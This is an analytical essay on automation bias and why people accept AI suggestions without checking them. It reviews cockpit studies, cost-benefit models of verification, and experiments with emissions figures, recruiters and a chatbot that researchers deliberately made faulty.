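# How convenience leads people to accept AI suggestions unchecked

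## Deference, scrutiny and the price of checking

AI software now offers people suggestions in many kinds of work, such as the rest of a line of code, a reply to an email, a figure from a long document or a diagnosis. Accepting a suggestion usually takes a keystroke or a click, while checking it can take anything from a few seconds to an afternoon. People often accept suggestions without checking them. Psychologists and engineers were studying this habit in process plants and aircraft cockpits decades before people used chatbots.

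When a programmer has typed half a line, the editor shows a guess at the rest in grey, and pressing Tab inserts it into the file. A programmer who accepts the guess without reading it closely saves some typing, and perhaps the small effort of working out what the line should be, but may not notice that, say, a loop stops one item too early. Skipping the check does no harm if the line is right, but a mistake stays in the file until a test fails or a customer encounters it.

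*Deference* is accepting an AI suggestion in place of one's own judgement, with little or no checking. *Scrutiny* is the checking a person does before accepting a suggestion, and *checking effort* is the time and mental work needed to find out whether it is right. Low latency and high fluency make deference easier without making the suggestion any better. *Latency* is the delay between a request (or a pause in typing) and the appearance of the suggestion. *Fluency* is how smooth, well-formed and confident the suggestion sounds, whether or not it is right. Designers can encourage scrutiny with a *forcing function*, an interface step that makes the user think before seeing or accepting a suggestion.

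### Counting wrong acceptances

*Over-reliance* is accepting wrong suggestions, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on how people check chatbot answers, defines both terms the same way. To measure either, an experimenter has to know which suggestions are wrong. The easiest way to know is to use *planted errors*, which are mistakes the experimenter puts into suggestions on purpose to see whether people notice.

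The *catch rate* is the share of wrong suggestions that the user rejects or corrects, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct suggestions that the user rejects or changes. If a tool makes 100 suggestions, 10 of them wrong, a user who rejects 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 90 correct ones has a catch rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 10%. A catch rate means little on its own, because a user can reach 100% by rejecting everything.

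A person who catches few of an AI's errors may still be acting sensibly. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) gives an example in which an AI answers correctly 80% of the time, partly correctly 10% of the time and wrongly 10% of the time, and checking takes more effort than it is worth. A perfectly informed user then accepts every answer, including the wrong ones. Biswas's over-reliance scale counts a partly correct answer as half an error, so this user scores 0.15 despite making the best available choice. One therefore needs some idea of how much effort checking would have taken before calling a wrong acceptance a bias.

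### From control rooms to cockpits

Engineers who automate a plant usually leave a person there to monitor the machine. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why that person is badly placed to do so. It draws on older vigilance studies, which found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

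A user who checks everything can end up with more work than a user with no tool. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The term comes from cockpit research of the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots fly simulated flights and, in *Automation Bias*, described the tendency as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished two kinds of resulting error. A *commission error* is following the system's wrong advice when other information would have shown it to be wrong, such as accepting a bad correction from a spell-checker. An *omission error* is missing a problem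 because the system did not flag it, such as overlooking a misspelling that the spell-checker did not underline.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment with 80 students at a simplified flight simulator. While following a moving target with a joystick, the students had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. Skitka's team told this half that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

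Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave wrong instructions on another six events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid still did better over the whole session because it was right on the other 88 events. They gave 88.67 correct responses, almost exactly what the aid would have scored alone, against 83.68 for students without it.

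Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66, from a questionnaire completed afterwards). Misplaced trust doesn't seem to explain these errors, because the students underrated the aid. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

Skitka then asked whether people who make commission errors look at the contrary evidence and discount it, or never look. Seventy other students read about a pilot whose computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show engine 2 failing. They chose which engine to shut down 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most people followed it.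 Paper scenarios are very different from a cockpit, and the inference rests on comparing two quite different tasks. Still, people used the contrary evidence sensibly when it was in front of them, while many did not use it when they had to look away from a moving target to get it.

In a further experiment, Skitka's team added the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid, told some students that they must check, and gave some a co-pilot. None of these measures reduced either type of error. Training that described both types reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, but did not change omission errors. This seems reasonable to expect, because a wrong instruction gives the user an occasion to check, while catching something the system has not flagged requires constant watching.

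### When a check pays

The decision to check is a kind of purchase. Let *p* be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss that the user bears if the error gets through, and *c* the checking cost. The user gains by checking when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one suggestion in twenty is wrong, a check finds four errors in five, and an error that gets through takes up ten minutes of the user's time later. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 minutes, or 24 seconds. If a check takes a minute, a sensible user skips it. If the tool improves until only one suggestion in fifty is wrong, a check saves less than ten seconds on average, and even a quick read may take longer than that.

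Suppose the same error now takes up ten hours of other people's time, because a wrong figure has reached a published report or a bug has reached customers. At the lower error rate of 2%, the check that saves the user under ten seconds on average saves everyone else 576 seconds. A one-minute check therefore takes the user longer than it saves them, even though it saves other people much more than a minute. Errors can get through without anyone being careless or confused, because most of the time saved by checking goes to people other than the one who would have to check.

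The inequality is a simplification. *L* should really be the loss minus the cost of repairing the error, a check can lead someone to reject a right answer, and every check also teaches the user something about *p*. A fuller version comes from Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves. Lijo, an independent researcher, treats checking as a search in which the chance of not yet having found the error shrinks exponentially with time. Checking then pays only when the tool's error rate is above a threshold:

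threshold = average time to find an error ÷ (downstream cost − repair cost)

If an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with downstream, checking saves time only when the error rate is above 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. It is about nine minutes for a tool that errs 5% of the time and about four minutes for one that errs 2% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of the work still goes out with an error, because the worker spends less time checking the better tool. These figures assume that the worker counts the full ten hours. If only one of those hours falls on the worker, the threshold rises to 5 ÷ 50, so a tool can be wrong almost one time in ten before checking it saves the worker time.

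In the model, when a tool errs more than about 8.5% of the time, a worker who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it really does finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner than a well-informed colleague. Once the time spent correcting mistakes is included, however, the task takes 33.5 minutes longer in total. A worker who thinks the tool errs ten times as often as it does wastes only about 7 minutes. These results describe an idealised worker and depend on high stakes, but they explain why deference can look productive when time is measured only until the work is handed over.

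There is a good case that deference is a reasonable saving of effort rather than a bias. The students in Skitka's study scored higher by relying on the aid, they were there for course credit, and pressing the wrong button had almost no consequences. When *L* is near zero, as it also is for an autocompleted word in a casual message, almost no check is worth making.

The weak point of this defence is *p*, because users rarely know how often a tool is wrong on their own kind of task, and finding out takes a lot of checking. Lijo calculates that showing with 95% confidence that a tool's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold would take 352 checked drafts without a single error. Few people who have stopped checking have done anything like that. Once they stop, they also lose the evidence that checking would give them. In Biswas's model, simulated users learn whether an answer is right only when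 they verify it, and an unchecked answer leaves them with a vaguer and more favourable impression. A policy of not checking may therefore begin as a fair estimate and continue after the facts no longer justify it. The term "bias" fits better in that case, and it also fits when people skip checks that were worth the effort by their own standards.

### Why a small, certain saving wins

Research on mental effort suggests that people do skip such checks. The standard test is the demand selection task, which *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* traces to Kool, McGuire and colleagues. Participants judge whether a digit is odd or even, or whether it is large or small, and choose between two sources of these problems. One source switches between the two questions more often, which makes it more tiring. The experimenters don't tell participants this or pay them to prefer either source.

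In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, about 800 participants chose the easier option 65% of the time. Those with higher IQ scores avoided effort slightly more, which doesn't fit the idea that people avoid effort because they lack ability. The preference is modest, though, and depends on how much the options differ in difficulty. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* found that people were largely indifferent when two tasks differed only a little. The difference is much larger between pressing Tab to accept an AI suggestion and checking it line by line.

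People also adjust their effort to what is at stake. In an experiment on choosing a film, *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* found that participants made little effort when every option was attractive, and worked harder when the options were poorer and choosing well mattered more. This fits the cost-benefit account, and the paper describes the behaviour as a reasonable adaptation.

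Studies of *cognitive offloading*, the use of outside aids in place of one's own memory or thinking, show that people can rely on these aids too much. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* reviews experiments in which people choose between memory and reminders, and they use reminders more than would be best for their own scores. Part of the reason is that they underrate their memory, which makes reminders a sensible choice given what they believe. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in one experiment a group made overconfident by practice and praise still used too many reminders. A liking for less effort would explain the rest, and *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* cites earlier evidence that paying people for making the best choice weakens the preference for reminders. *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder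 setting* mentions other possible reasons: a wish to get a task over with, a taste for steady results over better average ones, and a fear of looking stupid.

None of these experiments involved an AI suggestion, so the step from reminders to chatbots is an analogy, though a fairly close one. At *p* = 0.02, forty-nine checks in fifty find nothing wrong, and the user notices the effort each one takes. The fiftieth prevents a harm that may otherwise have occurred weeks later or to someone else, while skipping a check saves effort immediately every time. *Alignment Debt* (2025) reports that people protect themselves by looking claims up in sources they trust, putting the same question to several models or asking someone local who knows, and that researchers have paid little attention to the cumulative burden of doing this daily.

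Other people's habits may also lead users to accept AI answers unchecked. Biswas simulated 400 users facing hard tasks with a poor AI, and over-reliance was about 0.30. It rose to about 0.51 when the simulation made accepting answers unchecked more attractive to users who saw others do it. Because that attraction was an assumption, the simulation can show only that over-reliance could reinforce itself this way.

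### Four ways for an error to get through

A wrong suggestion in the finished work looks the same however it got there, but the remedy depends on the route.

Often the user did not check the suggestion at all. Skitka's scenario results suggest that this was the main source of commission errors in the simulator, and the obvious remedy is to make checking easier or accepting slower.

Sometimes the user checked and did not see the error. This is a low *d* in the inequality, and telling people to check more carefully may not raise it much. Bainbridge's operators were in a sense checking when they copied numbers into a log without taking them in, and so is a reader who goes over a fluent paragraph on an unfamiliar subject. Lack of skill or knowledge is a real cause here, and time alone does not make up for it. In Lijo's model, a worker who needs five minutes on average to find an error will still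 miss it more than a third of the time after looking for five minutes.

Users may also notice an error and leave it in because correcting it takes effort. Someone who would have to retype a figure or rewrite a paragraph may decide that the flaw is tolerable. Catch rates then fall even though the user was fully attentive, which is why experiments that vary only the effort of correcting are so useful.

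Finally, users may give up a correct answer of their own, as when a doctor reaches the right diagnosis, reads a different one on the screen, and switches. Trust in the system or self-doubt explains this better than saving effort does, since the user had already done the work. *The Decision to Verify* cites research by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people followed AI advice against clear evidence and left themselves and others worse off. Experimenters can detect this behavior only if they record the user's own answer before showing the suggestion, and many studies do not.

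### Algorithm aversion

People also err in the opposite direction. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. It is clearest after the algorithm has made a visible mistake, when people abandon it even if it still outperforms the human alternative. This leads to under-reliance and a high false rejection rate. Other experiments have found *algorithm appreciation*, in which people give more weight to an algorithm's numerical estimates than to another person's. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, interprets the two findings together as a sign that reliance depends more on recent errors and context than on a settled attitude of trust.

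Pyae's own survey of 153 chatbot users, most of them students, fits that view. About two thirds agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, and those who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say so (the correlation was 0.01, though a sample of this size could miss a weak link). The survey relied on people's reports of their own habits, with one question for each, and people can easily say they double-check when they don't.

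Aversion and deference can easily occur in the same person. Checking gives users far more chances to see a tool fail, which may leave them with a lower opinion of it than it deserves. In Biswas's model, users have no built-in dislike of algorithms, but aversion still appears because a verified error changes a user's beliefs more than an assumed success does.

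## Reviewing extracted figures and job applications

Two experiments on office work each changed one factor that helps determine whether a suggestion is worth checking. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) made rejecting a suggestion more laborious. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua changed how often the suggestions were wrong.

### Correcting emissions figures

Beck and colleagues showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Companies report emissions from their own operations as Scope 1, from the energy they buy as Scope 2, and from the rest of their supply chain as Scope 3. Each table came with one figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as the company's Scope 3 emissions in 2020, and participants marked it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually prepared the figures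 by hand, modelling the planted errors on mistakes that language models had made with such tables. Experts had provided the correct figures for comparison.

The researchers randomly and independently varied three conditions, giving eight groups. Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the other half only had to mark it. Half began with three correct figures and half with three wrong ones. Half could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%. This design allows each comparison to use the whole sample. For example, everyone who had to type corrections can be compared with everyone who didn't, with the other two conditions evenly mixed in both groups.

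Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, because the first three were part of the treatment. Four of the seven figures were wrong. Accuracy was the share of the seven that a participant judged correctly, so someone who rejected every figure would score 57% and someone who accepted them all would score 43%. Marking a wrong figure as incorrect counted as a catch, whatever value the participant then typed.

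Participants who had to type corrections caught a smaller share of the wrong figures, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected a smaller share of the correct ones. They were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% compared with 66% for the other participants, but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent. The extra typing seems to have made people more reluctant to reject a figure, but no worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

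The abstract gives a gloomier impression. Beck and colleagues write there that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" and led people to accept more wrong suggestions, and that people who favour automation showed "dangerous overreliance". They leave out the accuracy figures and the drop in false rejections. In the abstract of the version published in Harvard Data Science Review (2026), they dropped both quoted phrases and wrote more plainly that participants made fewer corrections and accepted wrong suggestions more often. They still left out the drop in false rejections, so someone who reads only the abstract would probably conclude that having to type corrections made the review worse.

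Beck and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid the answer that creates extra work. That probably accounts for the missed errors, but the fewer false rejections could have another cause. People who have to type the right value must search the table for it, and if they find only the AI's figure, they learn that it was right. In that case the typing box worked partly as a forcing function. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

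Whether the typing requirement is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose the requirement lowers the share of wrong figures that reviewers catch by three percentage points and the share of right figures they reject by four. With four wrong figures for every three right ones, the two effects on accuracy cancel out. If only 5 figures in 100 are wrong, reviewers would miss 0.15 more wrong figures per hundred but change 3.8 fewer right ones. An employer might still dislike the requirement if a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge the figures and another supply the replacements.

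The bonus made no meaningful difference to any of the measures. It was a weak incentive, since a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth 7.5 pence on average and the task paid £1.95. Participants may also have already been trying as hard as they could. Stronger incentives can work. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, found that people followed wrong AI advice less when they earned money for right answers and were penalised for wrong ones.

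Starting with three wrong figures instead of three right ones made no difference either. This is surprising, because people in studies of algorithm aversion react strongly to mistakes they see an algorithm make. But an error can put someone off a tool only if they notice it, and many participants may not have noticed all three.

### Errors that people looked at and missed

Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had supposedly garbled the digits, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong cell of the table and so belonged to another year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules about which figures count.

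The same lack of knowledge led people to reject a correct figure. In a table from BlackBerry, the suggested figure was right, but recognizing this required knowing that companies count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, one based on the contracts they have signed and the other on the local grid's average. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure.

These people looked at the figures before moving on. They spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, a long time to check one number, and almost exactly as long on wrong figures as on right ones. Most of the definition errors therefore look like cases where people checked the figure but were unlikely to find the error. Making it easier to reject a figure, or paying people more to get it right, would do little to help someone who doesn't know the rule.

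Effort still mattered for the simpler errors. Spotting two swapped digits requires no understanding of emissions accounting, yet participants let 18% of those errors through. In the regression, people who spent longer on the task caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. No group worked without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes people would have made reading the tables by themselves.

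### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, 1,230 participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The rest joined later and did not take the survey. People with less favourable views caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures, and they were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues describe attitudes as a stronger predictor of performance than demographic factors.

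There are two reasons to be careful with this finding. The researchers could not assign people to be sceptical, so some other trait of the sceptics may explain their results. The task also favoured sceptics, because most of the figures were wrong. If a tool is wrong one time in twenty, people who habitually doubt it will mostly replace correct figures with wrong ones.

Experiments on investment advice suggest that disliking AI gives people only limited protection from its advice. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023) reports two such experiments, with 138 and 578 people. In each round, participants chose how much to invest, saw advice from an AI or a person, and then made a final choice. Musso and Kappes measured the *weight of advice*, or how far someone moves from their first figure towards the adviser's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means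 adopting it completely.

Participants slightly preferred human advisers, but they gave advice an average weight of 0.43 whether it came from a human or an AI. Only those with a strong preference gave more weight to the adviser they preferred. The conflict with Beck's result is therefore smaller than it first appears, since a strong dislike of AI did have an effect.

People may not know how they will respond to AI advice. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people who received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Most chose the professional when free to choose, yet those who received ChatGPT's recommendations followed them more often than those who received the professional's. Conversely, Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people rated AI advisers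 as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their donations to charity were no different from those of people who had received no advice.

Wrong advice can be just as influential when people have an obvious reason to distrust it. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered participants two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the worse fund cut the share who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. The effect was no weaker when participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome.

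The results probably differ from those of Beck's study because a sceptic who doubted an emissions figure there could check it against the table. Someone who doubts investment advice usually has nothing so simple to check it against, and can't work out which fund to buy from suspicion alone.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's experiment tests whether people try less when the AI is better. It is based on a small model in which a recruiter sees an AI recommendation and can either follow it or find out the truth about the candidate at a cost, *C*. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one 0, so investigating makes sense only when the chance that the recommendation is wrong is greater than *C*.

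Suppose *C* is 0.2 and every recommendation from a given AI is equally likely to be right. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the recruiter investigates every candidate and makes no mistakes. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the chance of an error is 0.15, which is less than *C*, so the recruiter follows every recommendation and gets 15% of the decisions wrong. The better AI therefore leads to worse decisions, although the recruiter is better off, with an average of 0.85 per decision instead of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The recruiter has acted sensibly in both cases, but the employer bears the loss from the errors.

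To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had measured people's numeracy, and so knew which candidates were good enough. Recruiters clicked buttons to reveal parts of each application, which let Dell'Acqua record their clicks and time.

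About a quarter of the recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and the instructions stated which. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each decision. The results cover the remaining 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The table combines the average for recruiters without AI with the differences that Dell'Acqua estimated for each of the other groups.

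| AI's own accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI were one percentage point more accurate than those with the 85% AI, a gap that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). The evidence is somewhat stronger on a ten-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence in each decision, where the two groups scored about 7.4 and 7.2 (*p* = 0.06). The claim that a better AI led to worse decisions therefore depends on how one scores confidence.

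The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than anyone else, although they did not reliably click on more information. Those with the 85% AI took about as long as recruiters with no AI. So the better AI did not make people hurry, but the worse one slowed them down, perhaps because they had to weigh a doubtful recommendation against their own impression.

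Popular accounts of the study often overstate its results. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's tables, the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically reliable. A Big Think article says they followed the AI "blindly", but they overruled about a quarter of its recommendations. The article also says that recruiters with the worse AI improved over time. Dell'Acqua makes a similar claim, but these recruiters' advantage over those without AI was 3.3 percentage points in the first half of the task and 3.1 in the second.

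Overruling correct recommendations was a larger problem in the data than inattention. The better AI was right 85% of the time, so recruiters who accepted every recommendation would have been about ten percentage points more accurate than the actual recruiters. Even those who knew that their AI was almost always right overruled it on about 15% of applications, and they were nearly always wrong to do so.

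Out of 100 applications, the better AI was right on 85, while recruiters followed it on 74 and made 74 correct decisions. By rough arithmetic, they overruled about 18 right recommendations and accepted about 7 of the 15 wrong ones, so they caught about half of the AI's errors. The same calculation for the 75% AI suggests that recruiters overruled about 23 right recommendations and accepted only one or two wrong ones, which would mean they caught about 95% of its errors. That seems implausible for people who were right 72% of the time on their own, so neither calculation should be taken as exact. Both calculations still support Dell'Acqua's view that recruiters missed more of the better AI's errors. But in both groups, rejecting good advice appears to have caused more wrong decisions than accepting bad advice.

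The model's weakest assumption is that a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer, which Dell'Acqua adopts to keep the mathematics simple. Under this assumption, underestimating the AI can never lead to worse decisions, because it only makes people investigate more. But in the experiment, recruiters who relied entirely on their own judgement were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Such recruiters will often be mistaken to replace a recommendation from an AI that is 85% accurate with their own opinion.

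Experience had mixed effects. The 75% AI raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points among recruiters who said they had considerable hiring experience, and by 0.4 points among the less experienced. The 85% AI raised it by 1.0 and 2.5 points respectively. Dell'Acqua concludes that experienced recruiters are better at improving on a flawed AI. The pattern is plausible, but these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. Experienced recruiters also gained less from the almost perfect AI (10.9 points against 16.8), which fits the idea that they were more inclined to trust their own judgment, whether or not they should.

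### When errors are rare

Neither experiment tested an imperfect AI whose errors were rare. Beck's participants saw more wrong figures than right ones in the part that counted, and Dell'Acqua's two imperfect AIs were wrong on 15% and 25% of applications. Many tools now make far fewer mistakes, and research on visual search suggests that people may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

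Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for a target among other objects, much as a baggage screener looks for a knife. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when 1% of them did.

Two changes in behaviour can produce this effect. People who rarely find a target learn to stop looking sooner. They also come to want stronger evidence before reporting one, because most of the suspicious shapes they have seen were harmless. This second change reduces both false alarms and catches, as the typing requirement did in Beck's experiment. Both changes could easily happen to someone reviewing AI suggestions, although checking a document differs from scanning an image because a wrong figure may look exactly like a right one.

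Fewer errors can get through even when users catch a smaller share of them. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch 60% of the errors, 4% of its suggestions end up as errors in the finished work. If a better tool is wrong 2% of the time and its users catch only 30% of the errors, the figure is 1.4%, about a third as high. Even if the better tool's users stopped checking altogether, the figure would rise only to 2%.

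An employer who replaces a tool with a slightly better one has more reason to worry about complacency than one who replaces it with a far better one. If the error rate falls from 10% to 8%, the finished work gets worse once the catch rate drops below 50%. If the error rate falls to 5%, the catch rate can drop to 20% before the benefit disappears.

The catch rate can also fall when users check just as carefully as before. Suppose a tool makes ten errors in every hundred figures, of which eight are garbled digits and two are errors of definition. People who perform like Beck's participants will catch about 72% of them. If the developer then eliminates the garbled digits, the same people will catch only 31%, because the remaining errors are the ones they never knew how to spot. These reviewers need to learn the rules, though a manager who saw the drop might blame laziness and tell them to be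 more careful.

Users of a more accurate tool also have to review more suggestions for each error they catch. In the example with error rates of 10% and 2%, a user of the first tool catches one error for about every 17 suggestions reviewed, while a user of the second catches one for about every 167. At 48 seconds a figure, the average for the later tables in Beck's experiment, the second user spends more than two hours checking for each error found.

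## Reasoning puzzles and quiz questions with a faulty chatbot

Beck's reviewers and most of Dell'Acqua's recruiters saw a suggestion on every item without asking for one. Chatbot users usually have to ask, so they decide first whether to consult the chatbot and then whether to believe it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured both decisions in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people.

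Their puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Unlike the emissions figures in Beck's study, answers to these puzzles can be checked with a little arithmetic and no special knowledge.

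Participants typed answers to seven puzzles, reworded so that fewer people would recognise them. Those given AI access had a ChatGPT window on the same page, which they could use as much or as little as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made ChatGPT give a short explanation with either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. It behaved normally on any other subject.

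### What people did with the answers

The first experiment involved 359 people in a university laboratory, about a third of whom had no AI. The others opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. After opening it, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Their catch rate was about 20%, and their false rejection rate was about 7%.

These rates count only the puzzles on which someone chose to open the chat, and people who ask for an answer are presumably inclined to use it. Participants consulted the chatbot and followed it on about 42% of all the puzzles where it was faulty. Even that figure includes some people who came up with the wrong answer themselves, because the chatbot gave the one that many people think of on their own.

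Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Participants without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which is 14.3 percentage points below the group without AI. When the chatbot was wrong, participants opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles. If it had no effect when they left it closed, they lost about 27 right answers for every 100 times they consulted it. They followed its wrong answer in about 80 of those 100 cases. Lost right answers account for about 27 of the 80, and in most of the other 53 they would probably have been wrong anyway.

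AI also made people more confident in their answers. Those with AI rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those without. Shaw and Nave stress that this happened even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and people who had received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. But participants with AI did solve slightly more of the puzzles overall, about 51%. If the ratings are read as expected scores, people without AI were overconfident by about 20 points and people with AI by about 26, so most of the overconfidence was present even without the chatbot.

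### How good the chatbot has to be

The same three accuracy figures show when access to this chatbot would be worth having. Let *q* be the share of puzzles on which it is right. Access raises overall accuracy when

*q* × 71.0 + (1 − *q*) × 31.5 > 45.8

which is true when *q* is above 14.3 ÷ 39.5, or about 36%. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, and so it helped on balance. Current chatbots do far better than that on short arithmetic puzzles.

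The calculation assumes that people would consult and follow the chatbot at the same rates whatever its accuracy, which is probably false. Users of a tool that was right only 36% of the time would notice many of its failures and open it less, while the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study seem to have caught a smaller share of errors when their AI was better. The calculation also treats every mistake as equally serious and every wrong answer as tempting and well explained, though some real errors are easier to spot.

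Someone who asked about every puzzle and always copied the answer would score the same as the chatbot, so they would gain only if it were right more than 45.8% of the time. The participants could gain from a less accurate chatbot because they were somewhat selective. They accepted right answers more readily than wrong ones, and they may have asked mostly about puzzles they would otherwise have got wrong.

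When the AI is more accurate, rejecting its advice becomes the larger risk. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. How the advice was presented changed how often participants followed it, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

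### A time limit

If people follow a chatbot to save time, a deadline should make them follow it more. In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of their 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest as long as they liked. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, which measured their unaided performance.

The 30-second limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the unaided puzzle, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others. But it did not reliably make people more likely to follow wrong advice, which they did 74.6% of the time without the limit and 72.3% with it. People also opened the chat slightly less often under the limit. This is understandable, because typing or pasting a question, waiting, and reading the reply takes up most of the 30 seconds.

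When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found more "surrender" under time pressure (*p* = 0.044), but that analysis compared people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and then solved the puzzle. Under the time limit, the share who rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. The share who rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. The share who followed the chatbot therefore rose by only about 4 points. The deadline seems mainly to have left people who doubted the answer without time to find a better one. Results elsewhere are also mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, suggests that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

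### Pay and feedback

The third experiment tested a remedy. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others received no bonuses or feedback.

Among people who had opened the chat, pay and feedback raised the catch rate from 20.0% to 42.3%. People given pay and feedback also followed right answers slightly more often, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Few remedies improve both figures. In Beck's study, for instance, requiring people to type corrections lowered both the catch rate and the false rejection rate.

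| Group | Accuracy without AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The table weakens the case that pay and feedback reduce deference to the chatbot. They raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points on the puzzle without AI, but by only 15 points when the chatbot was wrong. The accuracy gap between puzzles with right and wrong advice was 36 points with pay and feedback, and 38 without. People who tried harder got better at the puzzles, and someone who can solve a puzzle can usually see that a proposed answer is wrong.

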